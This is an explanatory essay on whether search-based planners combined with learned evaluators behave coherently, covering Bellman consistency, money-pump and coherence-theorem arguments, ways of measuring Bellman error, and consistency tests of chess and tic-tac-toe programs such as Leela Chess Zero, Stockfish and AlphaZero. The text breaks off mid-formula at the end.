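# Search and planning over inconsistent learned evaluators: is the combined system coherent, and whose objective does it optimize?

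## What is a planner wrapped around a learned evaluator, and what would make it coherent?

Many AI systems choose what to do by combining a neural network, which estimates how promising a situation or plan is, with an algorithm that looks ahead, uses those estimates to compare possible courses of action, and picks one. The strongest Go and chess programs of the late 2010s worked this way, as do some robot controllers and some systems built around language models. The network learned from a limited set of examples, and its estimates can contradict one another, so it is unclear whether the combined system behaves as if it had settled preferences and, if it does, where those preferences come from.

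### The parts

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as a chess position and whose turn it is. An action moves the system from one state to the next, and sometimes chance also affects which state follows. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. A reward is a number the designers assign to what happens. In chess, it might be 0 for every move until the end, then 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The value function gives the total reward to expect from each state onward, under either a given policy or the best possible one.

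A laptop can compute the exact value function for noughts and crosses. Go has far too many positions for that, so engineers train a network to approximate the value function. Such a network is a learned evaluator, as is a network that scores actions or whole plans. The planner is the algorithm that uses the evaluator's output, and the two together are the combined system.

In tree search over a value network, the planner grows a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. Monte Carlo tree search, the usual version, walks down the tree many times. Each walk ends at a new position, the network scores that position, and the planner averages that score into the value of every move along the path. When the search budget (the number of walks allowed) runs out, the planner usually plays the move it has visited most.

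Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, is common in robotics. The controller uses a model of the robot to predict the effects of, say, the next twenty actions, and finds the sequence with the best predicted result. It executes only the first action, observes where the robot ended up, and plans again. Twenty actions cover only a short time, so the controller adds a score for the last predicted state to account for what happens afterwards. A learned value function can supply that score.

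The third family joins a language model to a classical planner, a program that takes an exact list of actions, starting facts and goals and finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goals. The user describes a task in ordinary language, the model translates it into a formal notation called PDDL, and the planner solves what the model wrote. This fits the pattern more loosely because the model's judgement is used to state the problem, so a mistake can change the goal itself. In other designs, the language model scores partial plans and a search chooses among them, which is much closer to the game programs.

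### A small disagreement

Suppose an agent can move from its starting state to A or to B. Each of these has a single forced successor, and no reward arrives on the way. The evaluator gives these scores:

| Move | State reached | Its forced successor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A planner that looks one step ahead compares A's score of 0.6 with B's 0.5 and picks A. A planner that looks two steps ahead compares the scores of their successors, 0.2 and 0.7, and picks B. Each planner correctly picks the higher score, and they disagree because the evaluator is inconsistent. A leads only to its successor, with no reward in between, so the two states are worth the same (ignoring any discount for delay), yet their scores differ by 0.4. For B the gap is 0.2. An evaluator with Bellman consistency, meaning that each state's value equals the immediate reward plus the value of what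 follows, would have no such gaps, and both planners would pick the same move.

We can't tell from these numbers which choice is better. The deeper search corrected a mistake if the true values are 0.2 and 0.7, but introduced one if they are 0.6 and 0.5. An evaluator's scores can also be perfectly consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose it scores A and its successor 0.6, and B and its successor 0.5, in a game where A loses and B wins. Search at either depth will then choose A and lose. Bellman error, which measures the inconsistency among an evaluator's scores, therefore differs from value error, which measures their distance from the true values.

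### Three demands

Here, a system is coherent if it chooses as if maximizing one fixed utility function, which assigns each outcome in a stated class a number for how desirable it is. This definition combines several requirements, and a system can meet some while failing others.

The weakest requirement is a single ordering over outcomes, without cycles. The A/B system meets this at any single search depth, because a planner that always picks the larger number cannot have cyclic preferences. It does not meet the further requirement that the ordering stay the same at every search budget.

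A planner is time-consistent if it would still choose the same plan later when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose B has a second successor, which scores 0.6, while the original still scores 0.7. A two-step search plans to go to B and then to the original successor. At B, the agent runs another two-step search, which reaches one state further. If the state after the original successor scores 0.3 and the state after the new one scores 0.8, the agent switches to the new successor, even though its search budget hasn't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. A three-step search at the start would have reached the same two scores, so replanning can reveal over time the contradictions that a larger budget reveals at once.

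*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023), a formal study of agents that leave some options unranked, states a strong version of this demand. A plan that is acceptable now must remain acceptable, and any continuation the agent finds acceptable later must have been acceptable to it earlier.

The words "a stated class of outcomes" matter because, without a limit on what counts as a different outcome, any behavior maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses a creature that only twitches on the ground. It maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the creature does in each exact history of the world and 0 to everything else. The A/B system would likewise count as coherent if "B after a two-step search" and "B after a one-step search" were different outcomes. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump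 Arguments* (2022) rules this out by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. For a game program, the natural outcomes are win, draw and loss, regardless of how long the program searched.

### Why incoherence might be costly

The usual argument for expecting capable systems to be coherent is that incoherent ones lose things they value. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom. This is called a money pump, because the person ends up with the same slice and one penny less. The person has followed a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some available alternative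 in at least one respect and better in none.

Yudkowsky extends the point from cycles to exchange rates. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, ending with 5 apples and 1 orange. No fixed price of oranges in apples is consistent with all three trades, and she would have done better not to trade. On this account, utility is a common unit for stating consistent prices. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results, which gives expected utility.

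Looking ahead protects an agent from the simplest pump, but not from every pump. Gustafsson shows that an agent that foresees all three offers in the simplest pump takes the first and refuses the second, so it pays nothing for what it could have kept. But he also constructs a pump that works on agents with foresight. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it holds A. It can first pay a small fee to keep A. If it refuses, it may take B, and if it refuses that too, it must choose between C and A. Reasoning backward, it would choose C at the last stage, so at the middle stage it would take B over C. The first choice is then between A minus the fee and B, and the agent pays because it still prefers A minus the fee. Many planners reason backward in this way, so better planning won't repair cyclic preferences.

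A variant of the money pump works on the A/B system if its search budget varies, but not if the budget is fixed. Suppose the system holds a place in B, and a trader charges 0.05, in the evaluator's own units, for each swap. With a one-step search, the system pays to move to A, which looks better by 0.1. With a two-step search, it pays to move back to B, so it ends up where it started but 0.1 poorer.

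### Does a theorem stand behind the argument?

Writers on AI safety often make the stronger claim that coherence theorems show that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows this. The best-known candidate, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, establishes that an agent can be represented in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not address dominated strategies. The complete class theorem from statistics does address them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Part of the dispute is about wording, since every theorem has assumptions. The substantive question is whether anything forces an agent to satisfy completeness, the axiom that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between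 them.

An agent with incomplete preferences has a preferential gap between some options, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, it may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If it were indifferent, the dollar would make it prefer the egg. A trader can try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg plus a dollar, and then the egg alone for the album, which would leave the agent a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. This policy blocks the money pump without ever requiring the agent to act against a preference.

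Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind. His money-pump argument for completeness assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it, so options declined earlier don't matter. Given this and several further principles, he builds a pump in which an agent with a gap in its preferences has to pay a small fee now, because refusing would leave it free to pay a larger one later. He claims money pumps for only three of the four axioms. For the fourth, continuity, which rules out infinitely large differences in value, he finds something that is almost a money pump.

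*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives a different reply. Two people share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first ranks anchovy above both and the second ranks it below both. The second therefore vetoes the change from mushroom to anchovy, and the first vetoes the change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can stay stuck with mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto with some probability, chosen so that anchovy turns up as often as before. They would then get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them in and become a utility maximizer. They present the argument as informal and note that the pair, oddly, think ahead when they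 sign but not when they trade.

That oddity looks like the crux. Petersen has the agent compare whole plans and discard any that is strictly beaten by a plan that was available earlier. He proves that an agent with preference gaps can then avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty. He also addresses the worry that such an agent would slowly come to act as if its preferences were complete. For cases without chance events, he shows that if the agent does not know the structure of the decisions ahead, this drift is permanently limited, and it does not happen at all if no new options appear. Thornley seems to be right on the narrow point that avoiding dominated strategies does not by itself require completeness.

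This probably doesn't help a planner with a learned evaluator much. A search that starts afresh from the current state has no record of the options it passed up, so it obeys Decision-Tree Separability by construction and cannot follow Thornley's policy unless someone adds a memory. Gaps are also rare in its inputs, because an evaluator that outputs one number per state ranks every pair of states, whether or not the ranking means anything. The training data can also leave out gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply preference data for aligning AI systems must generally pick one of two alternatives and may not call them incomparable. The A/B system's problem is that it has two complete rankings, and the search budget determines which one it acts on.

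A possible loss does not guarantee a correction either. Grace treats coherence as an incentive, which changes how likely various behaviours are without ruling any out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says the incentive changes a system from within only if the system can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic loss large enough to matter, is moved by that loss, and can alter its own preferences. A network with frozen weights fails the last condition. Its designers can still retrain it, and Grace counts pressure on the process that produces an agent as another route to coherence. The strength of that pressure is unknown.

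Two questions are therefore open for any combined system. The first is whether it is coherent, meaning that a single utility function over a class of outcomes fixed in advance accounts for its choices at every budget and every moment. The second is whether that function expresses the objective of the rules, the network, the search procedure or the written problem. Answering the first does not settle the second. For example, the evaluator that scored A and its successor 0.6 in a game where A loses gave the planner a single stable ordering, but that ordering was wrong by the rules of the game.

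## How can one measure whether an evaluator agrees with itself?

The A/B example had only four scores, so its contradiction was easy to spot. A value network for Go can score more positions than anyone could list, and nobody knows the true values of most of them. A tester can still measure the network's consistency, because Bellman consistency relates each score only to the scores one step later. The tester can sample a position, work out the positions that can come next, and check whether its score is consistent with theirs.

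### The Bellman equation

For a fixed policy, the value function v satisfies this equation at every state s:

v(s) = average of [r + γ · v(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the next step and s′ is the state that follows. The average runs over the actions the policy might take and over anything left to chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For an agent that always acts optimally, the best action replaces the policy's mixture of actions:

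v(s) = maximum over actions of the average of [r + γ · v(s′)]

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bellman equations as turning a long-term problem into a one-step consistency condition. In a two-player game, the Bellman optimality equation uses a minimum instead of a maximum when the opponent is to move.

The Bellman error at a state is the left side minus the right side, with the evaluator's scores in place of v. The gaps in the A/B example are Bellman errors of 0.4 at A and −0.2 at B. A positive error means the score drops when the agent moves on, though nothing has happened to justify it. To get one number for a whole evaluator, researchers usually average the absolute or squared errors over many states.

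Without rewards or discounting, the fixed-policy equation reduces to the condition that the current score equals the average of the next scores. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and recent work tests language models' stated beliefs for the same property. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's belief before and after it reasons or debates, and measures how well the first belief predicts the direction of the change. A rational reasoner's first belief should not predict the direction at all. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to beliefs that shift as a model conditions on its own earlier answers. Neither test refers to the correct answer, which is convenient but also a weakness, because a model that gives every claim a probability of 50% and never updates would pass both perfectly.

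### Checking scores without knowing the goal

An analogy from programming shows why a local check can work. Suppose a program stores the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each entry from the third on should be the sum of the two before it. If a fault changes the 8 to 11, anyone who looks at 3, 5 and 11 can tell that something is wrong without recomputing the rest, though not which of the three entries is at fault. The check misses some faults. If the cache started with 2 and 2, every later entry would be double its proper value, but every sum would still be correct.

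A value function is also a cache. It stores the best result the agent can reach from each state, so the agent needn't search to the end every time. For example, a player might hold a whole number from 0 to 99 and have ten turns to change it, with only the final number earning points. If the player can change 23 to 22, 25 or 70, or keep it, the stored value of 23 after five turns must equal the largest of the stored values of 22, 23, 25 and 70 after six turns.

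This condition does not involve the points each number earns, which enter only in the last column of the table. A tester who knows the permitted moves can therefore detect an incoherent table without knowing the goal. A table that passes every check could still serve any goal, because each assignment of points has its own coherent table.

### From scores to choices

Coherence, as defined earlier, concerns a system's choices, and inconsistent scores do not always make them incoherent. The one-step A/B planner always goes to A and ends at A's successor. An agent that valued A's successor above B's would do the same, so this behavior is optimal for some utility function over final states. However, the evaluator's own scores rank those states in the opposite order, with 0.2 for A's successor and 0.7 for B's.

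In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell identify which policies are not optimal for any such utility function. In their setting, the agent sees the whole state, each action leads to exactly one next state, and only the state at a fixed final time has value. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal, so they set that case aside as trivial. They show that a policy is optimal in no other case if and only if its choices contradict one another in a chain that links all the final states.

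The proof starts by supposing that a policy is optimal for some values of the final states. Those values determine the value of every earlier state, as in the number game, and an optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest value. Suppose also that two states at the same time step both allow a move to X or to Y, and that the policy picks X from one and Y from the other. The first choice requires X to be worth at least as much as Y, and the second requires the reverse, so X and Y have equal value. Each is worth as much as the final state the policy reaches from it, so those two final states are also equal in value. Every further contradiction adds an equality, and once the equalities link all the final states, they all have the same value.

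The converse can be proved by grouping final states that the policy's choices force to be equal. Preferences between groups cannot form a cycle, because the members of a cycle would have to be equal and would already be in the same group. If there is more than one group, one can number the groups from least to most preferred, and the policy is optimal for those numbers.

Their example of an incoherent policy is one that always stays where it is although it could move anywhere. Suppose a controller could switch a lamp between three colors at every step but never does. If the controller is optimal and leaves a red lamp red when green is available, red must be at least as good as green. Leaving a green lamp green implies the reverse. The controller is therefore optimal only if the color doesn't matter. This argument uses no trader or money pump. It also extends to nearly optimal policies, for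 which contradictory choices imply that the values are close instead of equal.

Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They say random transitions would be easy to add, but hidden state breaks the proof, because a value function over states makes little sense for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in. A robot with a camera usually has this problem because it sees only part of its surroundings, unlike a Go program, which sees the whole board.

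Commenters on the post also noted that the theorem rules nothing out if the agent always starts in the same place and only one route leads to each state, because any path is then the best way to wherever it ends. One commenter imagined a building with two doors and two prize rooms. An agent that goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door contradicts itself if only the rooms count, but not if the final state also records which door it used. Another commenter objected that coherence theorems usually start from preferences and derive a utility function, while this one assumes values over final states. That seems right, but it matters little for a measurement, because the tester has to fix the class of outcomes anyway.

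### Why the rewards must be fixed in advance

Similarly, if the tester may choose the rewards, any function v can pass the test of scores. When the reward for each step is v(s) − γ · v(s′), the right side of the Bellman equation becomes v(s) − γ · v(s′) + γ · v(s′) = v(s), so the equation holds everywhere.

In the A/B example, this means a reward of 0.4 for passing through A and a penalty of 0.2 for passing through B. These are the same two Bellman errors as before. In general, the Bellman error is the reward that would make the evaluator consistent, minus the real reward. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define this implied reward for any value predictor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a fixed policy, value functions and rewards on states correspond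 one to one.

If every transition gets its own reward by this formula, the terms along a path cancel in pairs, and every path from a given start is worth the same in total. The evaluator is then right about everything because the agent's choices don't change the total. This is another form of the toy theorem's trivial case.

An agent's behavior doesn't determine its reward or value function either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus for randomizing. They prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal and v its value function. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy supplies 20 independent numbers, since the three probabilities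 in each state add up to 1, and v supplies the other ten, one for each state.

A related result applies to language models. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats text generation as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and each action appends a token, meaning a word or part of a word. The model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. In the "soft" version of the Bellman equation, a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one, and better actions are more likely but not certain. The paper shows that any language model's token scores are the optimal soft values for some reward, which can be found by rearranging the equation, much as above. It notes that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. Because the result holds even for a model that writes nonsense, it is not evidence that language models have coherent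 goals.

Restricting rewards to the final text would not make the test work, because a text contains every step that produced it, and once two texts diverge they never become identical again. The tester would have to group final texts by something coarser, such as the answer they give.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a non-trivial test on language models. The test used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations, two endings, and a probability of reaching each ending from each start. The researchers estimated a model's utility for all four situations from its choices, then measured how well a value function with rewards only at the endings fitted those utilities. The fit improved substantially with model size but stayed poor when they substituted unrealistic probabilities. *Utility Engineering* takes this as a sign that some of the utilities depend on causal links between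 outcomes. The utilities may instead reflect the models' prior knowledge of which situations usually turn out well, with little use of the stated probabilities.

This problem is easier to avoid for evaluators in games, because the rules fix the reward at zero until the last move and testers can't change it.

### Does a low Bellman error mean an accurate evaluator?

With the rewards fixed and a discount below 1, only the true value function has zero Bellman error at every state. It is tempting to infer that an evaluator with a small Bellman error is nearly right. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this inference fails, starting from a short identity. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so subtracting them from the evaluator's scores leaves

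Bellman error at s = value error at s − γ · average value error at s′

A large Bellman error is therefore strong evidence of a mistake. The error of 0.4 at A means that the score of A or of its successor is off by at least 0.2. A small Bellman error is much weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because two large value errors with the same sign can nearly cancel.

Suppose γ is 0.99, a common choice, and one evaluator overrates every state by 1. Its Bellman error is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 everywhere. A second evaluator is also off by 1 in every state, but too high or too low at random. Its average absolute Bellman error is 1, a hundred times larger, even though the two evaluators are equally inaccurate. If the first evaluator overrated every state by 100 instead, the two would have the same average absolute Bellman error.

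Inverting the identity gives the value error at a state as the discounted sum of the expected Bellman errors from that state onward, so small errors of the same sign can add up to a large one. Fujimoto and colleagues use this to show that if the average absolute Bellman error over the states a policy visits is E, the average value error lies between E/(1 + γ) and E/(1 − γ). For E = 1 and γ = 0.99, the range is about 0.5 to 100.

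Board games usually have no discount, so a constant error cancels completely between successive positions. An evaluator that is 0.5 too high throughout a 100-move game has no Bellman error until the last move, where the rules supply the true result, so its average Bellman error over the game is 0.005. As with the Fibonacci table that started with 2 and 2, only a check against the known endpoint reveals the mistake.

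So far the tester has been able to check every state. In practice the tester has only a sample, and an evaluator can have zero Bellman error on that sample while its scores are wrong. Take two states, the second following the first, with no reward anywhere, so that both are worth 0. The data contain the step from the first state to the second but nothing about what comes after. An evaluator that scores them 99 and 100 has a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 on all the available data, as would any other pair of scores in the same ratio. Conversely, an evaluator that correctly scores the first state at 0 can show a large Bellman error there because its score for the second state is wrong.

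Fujimoto and colleagues then checked whether any of this happens with ordinary training methods. They used five simulated robot tasks and asked networks to predict how well a fixed expert policy would do. One method minimizes the Bellman error directly. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, trains the network toward the reward plus the discounted next score, but takes that next score from a frozen copy that it updates only now and then. Without a frozen copy, the targets move whenever the network changes, and the network ends up, in the words of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), "chasing its own tail". The data came either from the expert itself or from the expert with random noise added to its actions. These are the results for the simulated humanoid, with squared Bellman errors and with value errors as a fraction of the average true value:

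| Source of the data | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Frozen copy: Bellman error | Frozen copy: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Expert, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Expert, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, the direct method's Bellman error is thousands of times smaller than the frozen-copy method's, but its value error is six times larger. As the data get noisier, the direct method's Bellman error falls while its predictions become about ten times less accurate. The frozen-copy method gave more accurate values on every noisy dataset in all five tasks. The simulators were deterministic, so measurement noise cannot explain the gap.

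The Bellman error can still be useful. When Fujimoto and colleagues tested networks trained by the same method on the expert's own data, the two errors were strongly correlated, presumably because such networks have similar biases. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, identify conditions under which Bellman errors pick out good policies from recorded data, and they get strong results with a more accurate estimator on tasks that include Atari games. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, had earlier found it a generally bad guide for improving a policy. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) summarizes the exception to their finding, which is that the measure can work if the sampled states match those an optimal policy would visit. These results suggest using the Bellman error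 to compare similar evaluators on relevant states, and not as a general measure of accuracy.

### Randomness and hidden information

Even computing the Bellman error is hard when chance affects what happens next. Suppose a state leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth 0 with equal probability, and the evaluator correctly scores it 0.5. Each recorded outcome is 0.5 above or below that score, so the average squared gap is 0.25 even though the Bellman error is zero. To separate luck from inconsistency, a tester needs either the transition probabilities or two independent continuations from the same state, and recorded data rarely contain the second continuation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this double-sampling problem makes it impossible to estimate the Bellman error from data with only one continuation per state without further assumptions.

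Hidden information makes self-agreement even harder to measure. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto construct environments that produce the same observable data but have different Bellman errors, so no amount of data can determine the Bellman error. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) proposes substitute quantities that observed data do determine. The same evaluator minimizes both the value error and one of these substitutes, the value risk.

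Van der Laan and Kallus use a weaker test, Bellman calibration, which pools all states with the same score and requires only that the score match the average of what follows. Suppose two positions both score 0.5 and their successors score 0.2 and 0.8. The individual Bellman errors are 0.3 and −0.3, but the pair is calibrated because the successors average 0.5. The test detects systematic overrating or underrating at a given score and ignores errors that average out. Recalibration can correct the scale of the scores, but it can't separate two states that the evaluator scored alike. Van der Laan and Kallus's bound on the value error includes a separate term for this lost information.

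### Agreement with a learned model

A system that has learned a model of its environment can use the model to check whether its value estimates agree. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that estimates a state's value directly, then again using one imagined step, two steps, and so on. The A/B table compares two such estimates. The paper treats the spread of the estimates as a sign of what the agent has not learned. In a simple one-dimensional example, the spread after training was zero at states like those in the training data and noticeable elsewhere. A wide spread means that the model or the value function is wrong, but a narrow spread doesn't show that both are right, because their errors may match.

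Training directly for such agreement is risky. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, point out that a model that predicts no reward anywhere agrees perfectly with a value function that is zero everywhere. In small random decision problems, they compared several ways of making a model and a value function more consistent with each other. Adjusting the values and predicted transitions, but not the predicted rewards, sped up learning. Adjusting the predicted rewards and transitions to fit the values did harm when the task was to evaluate a fixed policy. This second method is close to the free-reward trick, except that the learning algorithm, rather than the tester, picks convenient rewards. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that training must also use real experience.

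### The errors that matter to a planner

A planner can choose correctly even when its evaluator's values are inaccurate. For example, if the evaluator overrates every option by the same amount, the planner still picks the right one, so the constant bias that Bellman error misses may do no damage. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) prove a version of this for learned simulators in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*. The error in comparing two policies depends on the difference between their average Bellman errors, so any error the policies share cancels. They used a learned simulator to rank 45 policies on each of two simulated robot tasks and compared its order with the real one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.96 on one task and 0.80 on the other.

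The bias leads to bad choices when it differs between the options, as in the earlier game, where consistent scores led the planner to choose the losing move A. Neither branch contains a Bellman error before the end of the game, and the starting state would also satisfy the optimal-choice equation if it had the same score as A. Self-consistency checks are least useful here, so a tester has to compare the scores with actual results.

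*Hista and Numca* (2026) compares the estimates of value networks used in training language models with a reference value. Its benchmark takes partly written answers to reasoning problems, has the model finish each one many times, and averages the results to get that reference. The networks' estimates regularly collapsed to a simplistic baseline that gave the training no useful guidance. If such a baseline barely changes from one token to the next, its Bellman error would be close to zero until the answer ends.

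## How consistent are the evaluators in superhuman game programs?

Chess suits these tests because it involves no chance and a tester can list every legal successor of a position. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. They looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value and compared Leela's scores for them.

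The scores run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. By default, Leela searched 400 nodes per position and gave the position the score of the best move it found. The study therefore measures the inconsistency that remains after a moderate search, not the inconsistency of the network alone.

### Four checks on Leela

Two of the checks are Bellman conditions. When only one move is legal, playing it should leave the score unchanged, as when A moves to its single successor in the A/B example. The recommended-move check extends this to any position. The best move leads to a position worth as much as the current one, so Leela's score should barely change after the move Leela recommends.

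The other two checks use symmetry. In a position without pawns or castling rights, the rules are the same in every direction, so rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the position's value. The other check, which the study calls position mirroring, works in any position and swaps the two sides' setups and the player to move. The Bellman equation implies these conditions too, because the original and transformed games have matching moves and final results, so the same values solve both. Because these checks compare positions that may be far apart in the game tree, they can catch a constant bias along one line of play, which the forced-move check misses.

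For three of the checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the board transformations they generated 200,000 random ones, giving both sides the same four pieces. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each and recorded the largest difference. The table gives the share of positions whose scores differed by more than each amount:

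| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

If we ignore draws, a difference of 0.05 is 2.5 percentage points of winning probability, so most of these failures are small. The large ones are rare but serious. Turning the board changed the evaluation of about 40 of the 200,000 positions without pawns by more than 0.75, which is most of the distance between a draw and a win.

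The rows are not strictly comparable. The board transformations had seven chances to produce a large difference, and they used artificial positions unlike those in Leela's training games. Mirroring is an easier test for Leela, probably because its network sees the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image are nearly the same input. Some of the difference after a forced or recommended move comes from the search, which averages in the scores of replies it explored and then rejected.

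Some of these failures affect the choice of move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's winning probability at 68%. After the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

### What more search changes

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different search budgets:

| Nodes searched | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 |
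|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | < 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | < 0.01% |

The first row comes closest to measuring the network alone, and it is far worse than the rest. Even a small search removes most of the large failures. Progress is slower after that, with an eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cutting failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

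These rates come from positions that were not chosen to be difficult, so they understate how often failures turn up when someone searches for them. Fluri and colleagues also searched with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random positions, keeps those where the evaluations of a board and its rotation differ most, and recombines and alters them. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, the difference exceeded 0.75 in up to 0.2% of positions in one run, and in 0.08% and 0.09% in the other two, compared with 0.01% in a random sample.

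The planner can also create inconsistencies. Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, uses a different kind of search, which skips lines of play that it can rule out as worse than one already found. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish with its neural network and with an older evaluation function handwritten by human experts. They gave each version enough search to match Leela's strength (about 81,000 nodes with the network and 4.1 million with the handwritten function). The handwritten version had fewer differences above 0.25 on every check. When they cut its search to 81,000 nodes, it became about as inconsistent as the network version or worse. They take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more than the quality of the evaluator.

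Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), traced many of Stockfish's symmetry failures to the order in which it lists legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, which affects what the search examines first and what it skips. They modified the program to list moves in matching order for a position and its mirror image. In searches ten half-moves deep, this eliminated about 95% of the differences in random positions and 64% in positions from online games. At 20 half-moves, it fully eliminated only 10% and 5%, so move order explains only part of the problem.

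Deeper search made failures much rarer in positions from real games, but not in an earlier study's dataset, which also included random positions and checkmate problems. Martin and colleagues call the effect of move order a feature of the search and not a bug, since fixing it would slow the program down without making it play better. That is a sensible view for a developer, but the combined system's score can still depend on move order, which has no bearing on who wins.

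Language models judging without a planner are much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts of future events strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, in 58.8% of their test cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on chess positions without pawns, asking for a score before and after the board was rotated by 180 degrees. No model's two scores were within three pawns' worth of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the models often called the rotated positions illegal.

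### Perfect play with wrong values

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero, the method behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs, on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so a computer can work out the true value of a position and compare the network's score with it.

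AlphaZero soon learned to play ordinary tic-tac-toe perfectly against a perfect opponent. Grupen and colleagues then checked its value network on every legal position and found many badly wrong scores, including confident predictions of a loss in winning positions. By their figures, about 4% of positions had a squared error above 3, where the maximum is 4. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training.

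The network also contradicted itself within a single position. It has two outputs, a value and a prior policy, and in some positions the policy favored a winning move while the value predicted a loss. The training objective permits this. For each position, AlphaZero minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

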